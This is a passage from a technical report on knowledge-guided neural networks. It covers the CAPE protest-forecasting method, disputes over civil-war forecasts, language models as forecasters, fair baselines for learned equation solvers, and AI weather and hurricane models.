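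A PINN can use a similar correction. In 2023, Zongren Zou, Xuhui Meng and George Karniadakis added a second network $s(x,t)$ to represent whatever the equation leaves out. Training then penalises $r(x,t) - s(x,t)$ instead of the residual $r(x,t)$. Their examples included fluids whose viscosity changes with the flow, for which the assumed equations were wrong.

However, setting $s = r$ makes the new penalty zero for any output of the main network. Where there are no measurements, the corrected equation does not constrain that output unless something else keeps $s$ small or smooth. A PINN with a correction therefore needs more data than one with a complete equation.

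### Letting the data set the weight

Cross-validation can reduce the weight of a false law, but it works poorly when the measurements cover only a small part of the range. In one of Dai and colleagues' piston tests, it gave the landmarks no weight because the held-back measurements came from the same small window as the training data. The error across the full range was 0.194. It fell to 0.090 when the researchers chose the weight using a joint score that added the disagreement with the landmarks across the full range to the error on held-back measurements.

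The joint score is useful only if the landmarks are roughly right, because it counts any disagreement with them as an error and so can't reveal that they are false. Giving the data and the landmarks equal weight worked about as well in these tests. When the knowledge is in doubt, a more informative test is to hold back the measurements at the edge of the range, such as those for the oldest concrete, and see whether the knowledge improves predictions there.

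### Allowing exceptions to rules

Logic rules often have exceptions, such as the housefly that flies and lays eggs but isn't a bird. Semantic loss keeps pushing until every example obeys the rule. The teacher method of Zhiting Hu and colleagues seems more flexible, because its constant $C$ sets the strength of the rule. If a network gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the teacher gives the answer that obeys the rule

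$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-C}}$$

Labelled examples can suggest a value for $C$. If 18 out of 20 obey the rule, $C = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$ makes this probability 0.9. With only 20 examples, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 99%.

With this value of $C$, strong evidence can override the rule at first. If the network gives "not a bird" a probability of 0.95 for a housefly, the teacher lowers it only to 0.68. But the network then learns to imitate the teacher, and the teacher applies the rule again to the new prediction. If this process were repeated on unlabelled images, the network would eventually classify the housefly as a bird. The method therefore needs labelled exceptions to counteract the rule.

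The penalty can also apply to a whole group of examples. If $\bar r$ is the average degree to which they satisfy the rule, the penalty $\max(0,\, 0.9 - \bar r)$ is zero as long as the average is at least 90%. Ten out of 100 animals can then break the rule without a penalty, and the images and labels determine which ones. If the exceptions are known in advance, adding them to the rule is simpler. For example, the rule can become "an animal that flies and lays eggs is a bird unless it is an insect."

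## What to do when no expert knowledge exists: forecasting societal events

Even a false law can improve a network's predictions, but Deng, Rangwala and Ning (2021) argue in *Causal Knowledge Guided Societal Event Forecasting* that knowledge-guided methods fail when no prior knowledge is available, as with societal events such as protests. Their solution is to estimate the effects of past events from data and use the estimates in place of expert knowledge.

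For each place, a network receives recent counts of different kinds of events and predicts whether a protest will happen there later. The counts come from news reports, which people or software sort into categories. In *A Survey on Societal Event Forecasting with Deep Learning*, Deng and Ning (2021) say forecasting societal events has been hard because researchers don't know their true causes or how those causes work.

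### Theories without equations

*Forecasting Civil Wars* (Blair and Sambanis, 2020) reviewed the accuracy of forecasts based on political scientists' theories of conflict. Models based on two of the most prominent theories of civil war were surprisingly inaccurate, and theories of state repression generally failed to predict repression. Many theories rely on features that change slowly, such as income per person, rough terrain and type of government, so they can't explain why a war starts this month instead of next.

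A theory of societal events also tends to give the direction of an effect rather than a formula for it. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) tested the hypotheses that protest builds on itself, that repression backfires, and that a sudden shock can trigger escalation. The models were trained on earlier days and predicted later ones, and their most important inputs were consistent with all three hypotheses. Recent state violence was the best predictor of escalation.

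Someone could turn this into a monotone penalty, which applies whenever predicted unrest falls as recent state violence rises. But the evidence comes from one uprising in one country, and elsewhere repression may frighten people out of protesting.

Other studies have found useful predictors of unrest, but no law that connects them to it. *From Seasonality to Semantics* (2026), which forecasts roadblocks in Bolivia, cites work by Hlatshwayo and Redl, who searched hundreds of social and economic indicators. Apart from past unrest, the most robust predictors were food price inflation and the spread of mobile phones. That is a good reason to include food prices in a network's inputs, but it doesn't determine how much unrest a 10% price rise should cause.

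Past violence is the most dependable predictor of further violence. A network can easily learn this pattern from event counts, so a penalty for it would probably add little. The pattern also can't help predict a first outbreak. Bazzi, Blair and colleagues (2019) used unusually rich data from Colombia and Indonesia to predict violence a year ahead in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Conflict Prediction*. Their models reliably found places with persistent violence but did poorly on new outbreaks and escalations.

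Deng and colleagues are therefore right that experts can't supply a usable law for protests. Political scientists disagree about whether theory can improve forecasts in some other way.

### The dispute over civil-war forecasts

Blair and Sambanis built a small model from theories of how conflicts escalate. Its inputs were counts of particular kinds of events from ICEWS, a database that software compiles from news reports. They found that it predicted the start of civil wars better than models that used many more event types without a theory, and better than models based on countries' slow-changing features.

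They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which a war starts gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case in which none does. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect. Their basic model had an AUC of 0.82 for forecasts one month ahead and 0.85 for six months.

Beger, Morgan and Ward (2021), in *Reassessing the Role of Theory and Machine Learning in Forecasting Civil Conflict*, re-examined the work and reached the opposite conclusion. They reported that two of the rival models contained errors and that Blair and Sambanis had scored their forecasts for early 2016 against ongoing wars instead of new ones. After they corrected these problems, several rival models did better than the theory-based one.

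The main disagreement is about smoothing. An ordinary ROC curve rises in steps, one for each war, and wars are so rare that the steps are large. Blair and Sambanis replaced the steps with a smooth curve of an assumed shape. A small example shows how this can change the winner. Suppose both models give four peaceful cases risks of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, but differ on the two cases in which a war starts:

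| Model | Risks given to the two wars | AUC from the steps | AUC from fitted bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% and 1.5% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| B | 4.5% and 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Model B ranks the wars above more of the peaceful cases than Model A does, so it performs better on the actual ranking. After smoothing, Model A performs better because its single score of 20% raises the fitted curve.

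Blair and Sambanis (2021) reply in *Is Theory Useful for Conflict Prediction?* that all of their critics' conclusions depend on smoothing, which they call a minor technical question. They extended the analysis and found that the theory-based model did as well as or better than the others on a range of measures. The two sides still disagree about whether the theory-based model is better. But if the ranking depends on how the curve is drawn, the difference between the models is probably small compared with the uncertainty from having so few wars in the data.

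Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, tested theories of violence between communities in West Africa, such as clashes between farmers and herders. They predicted this violence in squares about 55 km wide, training on data from 2012 to 2019 and testing on 2020. One group of inputs represented environmental explanations, such as drought and lost farmland, and another represented explanations based on government, such as trust in local leaders.

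Each group improved on a basic model that used only population and night-time lights. Neither group made any real difference once the model included the history of conflict. Results often varied more between repeated runs of the same model than between models with and without the theories.

This doesn't refute Blair and Sambanis, because their theory was about escalation and their inputs were a kind of conflict history. They also found that recent events can substitute for a country's slow-changing features over short periods.

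The West African study also shows how hard it is to judge a theory by its forecasts. When the model left out conflict history, the environmental inputs improved predictions more than the governmental ones. But in the full model, a method that divides each prediction among its inputs attributed more influence to the governmental ones.

Even if Blair and Sambanis are right, their theory only helped them choose the inputs. It didn't give them an equation or rule to put in the loss function.

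### How CAPE learns a substitute

Deng and colleagues call their method CAPE. It uses 20 types of events, including appeals, demands, threats and protests themselves, and has four steps.

The first step is to identify "treatments", a term taken from medical trials. An event type counts as a treatment if it was at least 50% more frequent in the last seven time steps than in the seven before, so a rise from 8 appeals to 12 qualifies. Deng and colleagues chose the 50% threshold by judgement.

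In the second step, a network estimates two probabilities of a protest for each type $j$: $\hat y_j(1)$ if events of that type have risen and $\hat y_j(0)$ if they haven't. The estimated effect is the difference,

$$\hat\tau_j = \hat y_j(1) - \hat y_j(0)$$

If the probability of a protest is 0.62 after a rise in appeals and 0.50 without one, the effect of the rise is 0.12. Only one of the two situations occurs at any given place and time, so training can compare only one of the two estimates with what happened. The other estimate relies on similar cases elsewhere in the data.

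Similar cases can mislead if an unmeasured factor (a hidden confounder) affects both the treatment and the protests. CAPE is meant to reconstruct such factors from recent event counts in each place and the places connected to it. The network compresses these counts into a vector and calculates the probabilities from it. An extra penalty makes the vectors for treated and untreated cases similar overall, so that the two sets of estimates don't come from completely different kinds of situation.

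The third step freezes this network and trains a second one to forecast protests. The 20 estimated effects determine 20 numbers between 0 and 1, written $\rho$, which adjust the event counts $x$ that go into the forecast:

$$\tilde x = x + \rho \odot F(x)$$

Here $F$ is a small network that transforms the counts, and $\odot$ means multiplication type by type. The original counts stay in the sum, so a bad estimate can't erase them.

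The fourth step is a range penalty like the one Muralidhar and colleagues used, but the range comes from the 40 estimated probabilities instead of an expert. It runs from the lowest estimate to the highest and changes with every place and time. If the estimates run from 0.35 to 0.62 and the forecast is 0.80, the penalty is 0.18. A forecast of 0.50 has no penalty.

The penalty is weaker than it looks, because the largest weight Deng and colleagues tried was 0.1. If protests follow such situations 80% of the time, then at that weight, with the usual loss for yes-or-no forecasts, a forecast of about 0.78 minimizes the average loss plus penalty. The labels therefore still affect the forecast much more than the range does.

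### The experiments

Deng and colleagues tested CAPE on four countries. The data for India came from ICEWS and the rest from GDELT, another database compiled by software.

| Country | Places | Period | Time step | Cases with a protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 14 states | 2000–2017 | 3 days | 30.1% |
| Nigeria | 6 zones | 2015–2020 | 1 day | 65.7% |
| Australia | 8 states | 2015–2020 | 1 day | 44.4% |
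| Canada | 13 provinces and territories | 2015–2020 | 1 day | 26.8% |

They added the third and fourth steps to two existing networks, one designed to forecast influenza and the other road traffic. They then corrupted the event counts with random numbers averaging between 1 and 25. One experiment corrupted only the validation and test data, and the other only the training data.

Deng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on cases with a protest and on cases without one. In the first test, CAPE's additions generally raised balanced accuracy and made results more consistent across repeated runs. Adjusting the inputs usually helped more than the range penalty. With noisy training data, the additions helped as the noise increased, but the range penalty alone sometimes did better than both together. The exact gains are hard to determine because the results are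 shown only as charts.

The noise could only add events, so the tests resemble double counting more than missing reports. Missing reports may be the more common problem in places with few journalists.

The estimated effects differed between countries. Earlier protests had a large effect on later ones in India and Australia. Of the effects shown, displays of military force had the largest in Nigeria, and threats had the largest in Canada. Deng and colleagues present these as hypotheses for further study, since unknown social factors could affect both kinds of event.

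### Are the estimated effects causal?

Nobody can observe what would have happened if appeals hadn't risen, so Deng and colleagues checked the estimates by matching. For each case with a rise, they found the most similar case from the same place without a rise and compared how often protests followed. CAPE's average effect for appeals differed from the matched result by 0.008 to 0.011, compared with 0.012 to 0.018 for the best rival method in each country.

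For "reject" events, such as a refusal to meet a demand, CAPE's errors were 0.012 to 0.016, and it beat the competing methods in three of the four countries. But in every country, a version of CAPE missing either its time or its place component did better than the full one. The differences are mostly within the variation between runs, so this test gives little reason to prefer the full design.

The remaining weaknesses are inferred from the design rather than shown by an experiment. Matching can't account for a factor absent from the data. Suppose reporters are present in a region half of the time. When they are there, recorded appeals rise 80% of the time, and recorded protests follow 60% of the time whether or not appeals rose. When they aren't, both figures are 20%. Appeals have no effect on protests in this example, yet the records contain a protest after 52% of rises and after only 28%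 of the other cases.

If the event counts used for matching don't reflect the reporters' presence, the matched effect will be about 0.24. The evaluation will then give a perfect score to a method that estimates 0.24 and penalize one that correctly estimates zero. If the reporters' presence also raises other event counts, CAPE can partly correct for it. But CAPE calculates its hidden factors from the recorded counts, so it can't correct for anything that doesn't affect them. In effect, it still assumes that the observed data contain everything needed to separate cause from coincidence.

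The definition of a treatment causes another problem. A rise is measured against an earlier period, but CAPE's inputs are the counts for only the seven time steps in which the rise occurs. Two cases can have identical inputs, with 12 appeals each, yet one counts as a rise because the earlier period had 8 appeals or fewer, while the other doesn't because it had more than 8. The estimated "effect of a rise" is then closer to the effect of having had fewer appeals earlier.

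Deng and colleagues also split the data at random instead of by date. In the daily datasets, neighbouring cases share six of their seven days of inputs. If the split treats each day separately, there is a 91% chance that the day before or after a test day is in the training set. The test then measures how well a network fills gaps in a period covered by its training data, which is easier than forecasting. The networks without CAPE benefit from this too, so the comparison may still hold, but the accuracy figures probably wouldn't hold if the data were split by date.

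Most importantly, CAPE's "knowledge" comes from the same records as its forecasts, so it can't add information that the data lack, as an expert's law can. Reorganising the information in the data may still help. For each of the 20 types, one of the two estimates is a forecast for the situation that occurred, so the range penalty partly makes the second network agree with a group of other forecasts. This kind of training can reduce errors without any new knowledge, as it did when Dai and colleagues retrained a network on its own predictions. Deng and colleagues didn't run CAPE with scrambled effects, a test that would have shown whether the causal estimates themselves were responsible for the gains.

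### Rules from event histories

Another substitute is a rule mined from past events, such as "if threats and appeals both rise, a protest follows". In 2012, Kira Radinsky and colleagues extracted pairs of causally linked events from news text. A mined rule can go into the loss like any other logic rule, and a person can read it and reject it if it makes no sense.

The main danger is that, with so many candidate rules, some will appear to predict protests by chance. ICEWS has more than 300 categories of events, which form about 45,000 pairs. Even if none of the pairs were connected with protests, about 2,200 would pass a statistical test at the usual 5% level. Each rule therefore needs to be tested on later events that were not used to find it. Even a rule that passes may be redundant, since a network trained on the same history could have learned it.

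*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared a handwritten rule with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Both predicted whether deaths from armed conflict in a country would rise more than 30% above their recent level in the next 30 days. The rule was that violence that is already accelerating will escalate. Violence counted as accelerating if deaths in the last two weeks were more than 1.3 times those in the two weeks before. The regression had 11 inputs describing recent violence and none identifying the country.

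Nemkova trained the regression on the earliest 60% of months in each of 22 countries and tested everything on the latest 40%. The 660 test cases included 132 escalations. The regression had an F1 score of 0.40. The rule scored about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.33 from predicting an escalation every time.

### Priors from language models

A language model is one possible replacement for the missing expert, because its training text includes a great deal of history and political science. Its estimate of how likely a protest is could serve as a range or a teacher for another network. Nemkova's study didn't do this, but it measured what such estimates would have contained for two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, which were given only the name of the country and the dates.

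The table gives F1 scores by how much attention the English-language press paid to each country, measured in articles per conflict event. This ranged from 0.29 for Myanmar to 63.9 for Israel.

| Method | Little coverage | Medium | Heavy coverage | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Llama, country and dates | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
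| GPT-4o, country and dates | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with little coverage. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. These answers reflect a country's reputation rather than its current situation. Used as a prior, they could only raise or lower all of a country's forecasts together, and a network can learn a country's average from its records.

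Adding the number of conflict events in the previous three months made the models' answers worse, except where coverage was heavy. Nemkova concludes that the models' fixed assumptions about each country overrode the evidence.

The comparison was not quite fair, however, because the regression received recent death counts, the quantity in question, while the language models received only event counts. The heavy-coverage scores also depend on just five escalations. The study is good evidence against asking an older language model for a prior based on a country's name, but it provides little evidence about newer systems that can search for information.

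### Language models as forecasters

These newer systems have improved quickly. They typically break a question into parts, search for recent news and combine several models' estimates. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events.

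Critics have raised two main objections. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges the problem. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, notes that forecasters received the current market price with each market question. None of the 527 forecasters tested, human or AI, reliably beat that price after a correction for the number of comparisons.

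Competitions in which AIs and people forecast at the same time avoid the first objection, and their results are similar. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which covers a wide variety of events, for the first time in September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest that summer, in which a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in 2026.

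de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, is a forecaster who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he works with a company that makes such systems.

These results are better than anything reported for priors from a country's name, but they don't settle the question for protests. Some of ForecastBench's questions come from ACLED, a database of political violence and demonstrations, but the published rankings pool them with questions about the economy, share prices and Wikipedia. A system could match the superforecasters overall and still do worse than them on conflict. Forecasting every state in a country daily also requires thousands of answers, which a small statistical model can produce much more cheaply.

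CAPE's penalty would also need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of a protest if appeals rise and the probability if they don't. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists answering such conditional questions among the abilities AI forecasters have yet to show. An ordinary forecast doesn't depend on them, so for a single important event it makes more sense to use the AI system's forecast directly than to turn it into a penalty for another network.

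## Testing whether the knowledge earned its place

Deng and colleagues never ran CAPE with scrambled causal estimates, so its gains may have come from something else. The same doubt applies to any knowledge-guided network. A penalty gives researchers an extra number to tune, discourages extreme outputs, and often exposes the network to inputs that have no labels. Any of these can reduce the error even if the knowledge is useless.

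### The comparisons a fair test needs

| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Same network without the penalty, tuned just as hard | Whether the penalty reduces the error | Whether the knowledge itself is responsible |
| Generic regulariser in place of the knowledge | Whether any similar restraint would do as well | Whether the outputs obey the law |
| Meaningless knowledge of the same form | Whether the content of the knowledge matters | Whether the real knowledge beats having none |
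| The law or a standard solver alone | Whether the network is worth training | Whether the penalty improved the network |
| Several amounts of training data | Where the gain fades | Where it would fade for another problem |
| Test data from another period or place | Whether the gain survives those new conditions | Whether it survives other changes |

Equal tuning matters because every extra setting is another chance to score well by luck. Suppose a penalty has no effect, but accuracy varies between random starts with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. If someone tries five values of $\lambda$ and reports the best test score, the penalised network will beat a single run of the plain one by about 0.6 points on average. Researchers should therefore give the plain network as many tries, choose the best version of each network on validation data, and compare the two on separate test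 data over several new random starts.

A generic regulariser can be a penalty on large weights or, for a classifier, a reward for confident answers. Rewarding confident answers accounted for most of the gain from semantic loss on handwritten digits. If a generic regulariser reduces the error as much as the knowledge-based penalty does, the knowledge may still be worth including to get consistent outputs.

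Meaningless knowledge should match the real knowledge in everything except content. For the lake network, it could be a rule that requires density to rise along a random ordering of the depths. One random order isn't enough, because it might do well or badly by chance. If we test 19 random orders alongside the real one, and the real one is no better than the rest, it would come first only one time in 20, which matches the usual 5% standard. The tests with shuffled graphs showed that false rules can also do harm, so the plain network has to stay in the comparison.

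All these comparisons require measuring error against observations or a trusted solution. The penalty is a poor measure, since Musah found that the network with the lower residual was often the one that broke an identity.

Biferale and Buzzicotti (2026), in *Generative AI in Turbulence*, warn that neighbouring snapshots of a turbulent flow are too similar to split at random between training and testing. They recommend splitting the data by independent experiment, distant period, region or physical setting, and choosing the out-of-distribution tests before the final model. For learned equation solvers, the survey by Dai and colleagues also recommends testing on new shapes, new grid resolutions and longer forecasts. Longer forecasts matter because small errors that hardly affect one step can build up over hundreds.

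### A gain that shrinks as the data grow

The river studies give a rough learning curve for models with a built-in law. The scores are median Kling–Gupta efficiencies (1 is perfect) over 531 US basins.

| Training data for each network | LSTM | LSTM that conserves mass | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years from one river | 0.493 | 0.580 | 0.087 |
| 9 years from one river | 0.649 | 0.660 | 0.011 |
| 9 years from each of 531 rivers | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

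The first two rows come from Li and Zhao and the third from Frame and colleagues. The comparison within each row is fair, but the rise from the second row to the third is only approximate because the two groups used different test years.

We can also express the gain as data saved. If we interpolate linearly between the first two scores in the LSTM column, the ordinary network would reach 0.580 with about 6.3 years of data. Conserving mass therefore helped a network trained on three years of data about as much as three more years would have. The saving is somewhat smaller if accuracy rises fastest at the start, as it usually does.

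The gain in accuracy from semantic loss on handwritten digits also shrank, from 20 percentage points with 100 labels to 0.02 with all of them (99.34% without the rule and 99.36% with it).

### Weak baselines

When the knowledge is a complete equation, researchers also have to compare the network with a standard solver. To examine how fair such comparisons are, McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method. Among those 76, 60 used a weak baseline, two were doubtful, and 14 seemed fair.

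The review left out PINNs because researchers already knew they were slower than standard solvers at forward problems. The figure of 60 out of 76 therefore shows how often researchers in a neighbouring field, which shares many of the same people and equations, got this comparison wrong, rather than how well physics penalties work.

McGreivy and Hakim judged each article by two rules, the first of which is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can always run faster on a coarser grid if we accept a larger error. In two dimensions, cells four times as wide reduce the number of cells by a factor of 16 and often allow time steps four times as long, so the solver does about 1/64 of the work. Many articles compared a network with the very accurate solver that had produced its training data, but the same solver on a coarser grid could also appear 64 times faster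 in such a comparison.

Their second rule is to use an efficient method for the equation being solved. The best choice can even depend on the size of the problem. For Poisson's equation, which many flow simulations solve to find the pressure, a direct solver is fastest on small grids, but a multigrid method, which combines coarse and fine grids, is fastest on large ones.

They then repeated the main comparison from ten articles with stronger baselines. Four of the results were:

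| Learned method | Reported speed | Speed against the stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator, two-dimensional flow | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Physics-informed DeepONet, Burgers' equation | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Flow solver with learned parts | Up to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
| Network for Poisson's equation | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

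The DeepONet is the closest to this report's subject, because its loss penalises the residual of the equation. The stronger baseline beat the network in seven of the ten articles. McGreivy and Hakim concentrated on much-cited articles about one- and two-dimensional problems with simple shapes, where standard methods do especially well, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. They also asked the original authors to check their judgements. Fifteen replied, six of whom disagreed, and the replies led to seven corrections.

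The review also found signs of reporting bias. Of 232 sampled abstracts with experimental results, 220 mentioned only successes, 12 mentioned successes and failures, and none mentioned only failures. McGreivy and Hakim then compared the 76 articles with 60 articles on PINNs, whose authors, they argue, must have known that their networks were slower than standard solvers. Among the 76 articles, 80% of abstracts compared the method's speed with a standard solver's, while 8% of the PINN abstracts did.

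Part of that gap comes from how the groups were chosen. Articles in the first group had to compare speeds somewhere, while those in the second did not. Better evidence is that only seven of the 60 PINN articles made the comparison anywhere in the text. Some authors may have left it out because they thought everyone knew the answer, but a reader new to the field would not have learned it from their articles.

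### Replies and later work

The best-known critical reply came from Johannes Brandstetter, who co-wrote one of the ten articles and co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulations. In *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024), Brandstetter accepts that unfair comparisons are a problem and calls for harder benchmarks. McGreivy reports in *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* (2025) that Brandstetter also argued AI might do better on complex industrial problems. The ten repeated comparisons can't settle that, because they used simple shapes.

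Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, took up a cost that speed comparisons usually omit. A learned solver has to earn back the time spent on producing its training data and training it. McGreivy and Hakim had given a formula for the number of uses $N$ at which it breaks even:

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{data}} + C_{\text{train}}}{t\,(1 - 1/s)}$$

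Here $C_{\text{data}}$ is the time spent generating the training data, $C_{\text{train}}$ is the time spent training the network, $t$ is the time a standard solver takes at the same accuracy, and $s$ is the speed-up. Suppose $t$ is one second, and the network needs 1,000 solved examples at one second each and another 2,000 seconds of training. It breaks even after 3,030 uses if it is 100 times faster than the solver, and still needs 3,000 uses if it is a million times faster.

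Huang and colleagues measured how many uses a Fourier neural operator needs to break even with a multigrid solver on a problem of flow through porous ground. For errors below 1%, the network broke even only after more than 30,000 uses. With 1,000 training examples, the number rose to about 900,000 on a grid eight times finer in each direction. The finer grid made the network slower but hardly more accurate, so the multigrid solver could match its accuracy on a coarse grid. The original article on the Fourier neural operator reported a speed-up of 440 times per solution, which shrank to about 1.5 times when Huang and colleagues included all the computing time.

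A physics penalty can reduce $C_{\text{data}}$ because computing the residual requires no solved examples. But an ordinary PINN gains little from this because it must be retrained for every new case.

Huang and colleagues also found that the best method can depend on the test problem. In PINNacle, a published benchmark, eight of the 11 kinds of PINN each came first on at least one of the 18 tasks. A new penalty that performs best on one or two equations may therefore do worse than other methods on another.

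Low error doesn't prove that a network has learned the intended structure. One study repeated experiments on a network designed around the Green's function, which describes how a system responds to a push at a single point. One version had a mean squared error of about $10^{-7}$, yet its learned Green's function lacked the required symmetry and broke the boundary condition. The network's errors were also 1.8 to 40 times larger than originally reported on every non-trivial problem. However, the study's version of the Fourier neural operator did better than the published one.

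### Weather forecasting, where data are plentiful

Stephan Hoyer, whose team at Google Research had reached similar conclusions about equation solvers, told McGreivy that he had moved to weather and climate because of such problems. Forecasters in those fields have decades of global data and check every forecast within days.

GraphCast, a Google DeepMind network from 2022, learned to predict the weather by training on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. Its loss was a squared error with no penalty for breaking physical laws. The training data still reflected physical laws, because ERA5 combines observations with a physical model. Most AI weather models also start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physical model helped to produce.

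GraphCast gives a single forecast, while its successors WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 give an ensemble, a set of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared both successors with the physical ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using land temperatures from 2022. The study defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day.

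| Forecast | Improvement in overall score, 3 days ahead | Improvement in predicting records, 3 days ahead | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physical ensemble with statistical correction | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physical ensemble | – | – | 39–45% |

The improvements are relative to the uncorrected physical ensemble, and the last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The corrected ensemble in the third row is the stronger baseline, since most weather services correct their forecasts before issuing them. WeatherNext 2's advantage falls from 25% to about 13% against that baseline. The correction also removed nearly all the difference in missed records, so the physical ensemble's main problem there was a bias that simple statistics can correct.

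### Why studies of extremes disagree

In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues had reported the opposite, that a physical model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than AI did. They tested AI models that give a single forecast. Suppose there is a 10% chance of 42 °C tomorrow and a 90% chance of 36 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 36.6 °C, so a network trained on squared error would hardly ever predict the extreme. A single run of a physical model gives one possible outcome, so it would sometimes predict 42 °C.

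The results also depend on how forecasts are scored. If we score them only on days when a record occurred, someone who predicts a record every day looks very good. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored the same forecasts in several ways in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* The physical model tended to win when they counted only days with extremes, while GraphCast and two other AI models generally won on scores that also penalised false alarms. One of those scores weights a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss, which favours cautious forecasts.

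*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tried to remove this effect by statistically correcting every model's forecasts before scoring them. After this correction, GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, gave the most useful information about extremes in most settings. The squared-error loss seems to be largely why extremes were missing, and a different loss restored many of them without a physics penalty.

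### Hurricanes and physical consistency

Hurricanes are a harder test because they are rare and their strength depends on small-scale processes near the centre. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a network trained on global weather and nearly 5,000 past storms. The network's three-day forecasts of path, strength and size are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. Its grid spacing is 28 km, much coarser than that of the physical models that specialise in storm strength, and its developers don't fully understand why such a coarse grid is enough.

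The results have held up in a new season. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model predicted storm paths five days ahead up to 30% more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. It only matched them on strength, and the best results came from a method that blends several models and corrects their biases.

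Other AI models have had more trouble predicting storm strength. ECMWF's own AI model did worse than a simple average of past storms. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes a fix that, according to Lowry, cut the error to a third in tests on 2025 storms. The fix was also a learned correction, with no physical law added to the loss.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, checked whether AI forecasts of storms make physical sense. Stronger storms have lower central pressure. The loss for WeatherNext 2 scores each quantity at each place separately, so it does not reward the right combination of wind and pressure. Wind and pressure in its 2025 storms nevertheless had a rank correlation of −0.83, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses of the actual weather. For about 90% of the 41 storms compared, it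 also gave better probabilities for storm positions than the physical ensemble.

But its peak winds were too weak, and the physical ensemble came closer to the right strength. A rank correlation also can't show whether a forecast conserves energy or mass, which matters more in a long climate simulation than in a forecast of a few days.

### A hybrid model and unfamiliar conditions

NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Hoyer and colleagues published in 2024, has some of the physics built in. A conventional solver calculates the large-scale motion of the air, and a neural network supplies the effects of smaller processes such as clouds. Its forecasts were about as accurate as the best AI models' up to ten days ahead, and about as accurate as the ECMWF ensemble's up to 15 days ahead. It reproduced the balance between winds and pressure differences better than GraphCast did, and it could simulate several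 decades of climate when given sea temperatures.

None of the 2026 evaluations above included NeuralGCM. But WeatherNext 2 now clearly beats the ensemble that NeuralGCM roughly matched, which suggests that purely learned models have moved ahead for short forecasts. These models also differ from NeuralGCM in size, resolution and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the physics. Weather forecasting shows that a network with enough data can do very well without a physics penalty, though the same network might still gain from one.

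An AI model can fail on conditions more extreme than any in its training data. In 2025, Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues removed all storms of Categories 3 to 5 from the training data of FourCastNet, an earlier AI model. Its general forecasts stayed as good as before, but it couldn't predict Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, it kept some skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A model could draw on other places in the same way to predict the heat records of 2022, since a temperature that breaks the record in one place may be ordinary in another.

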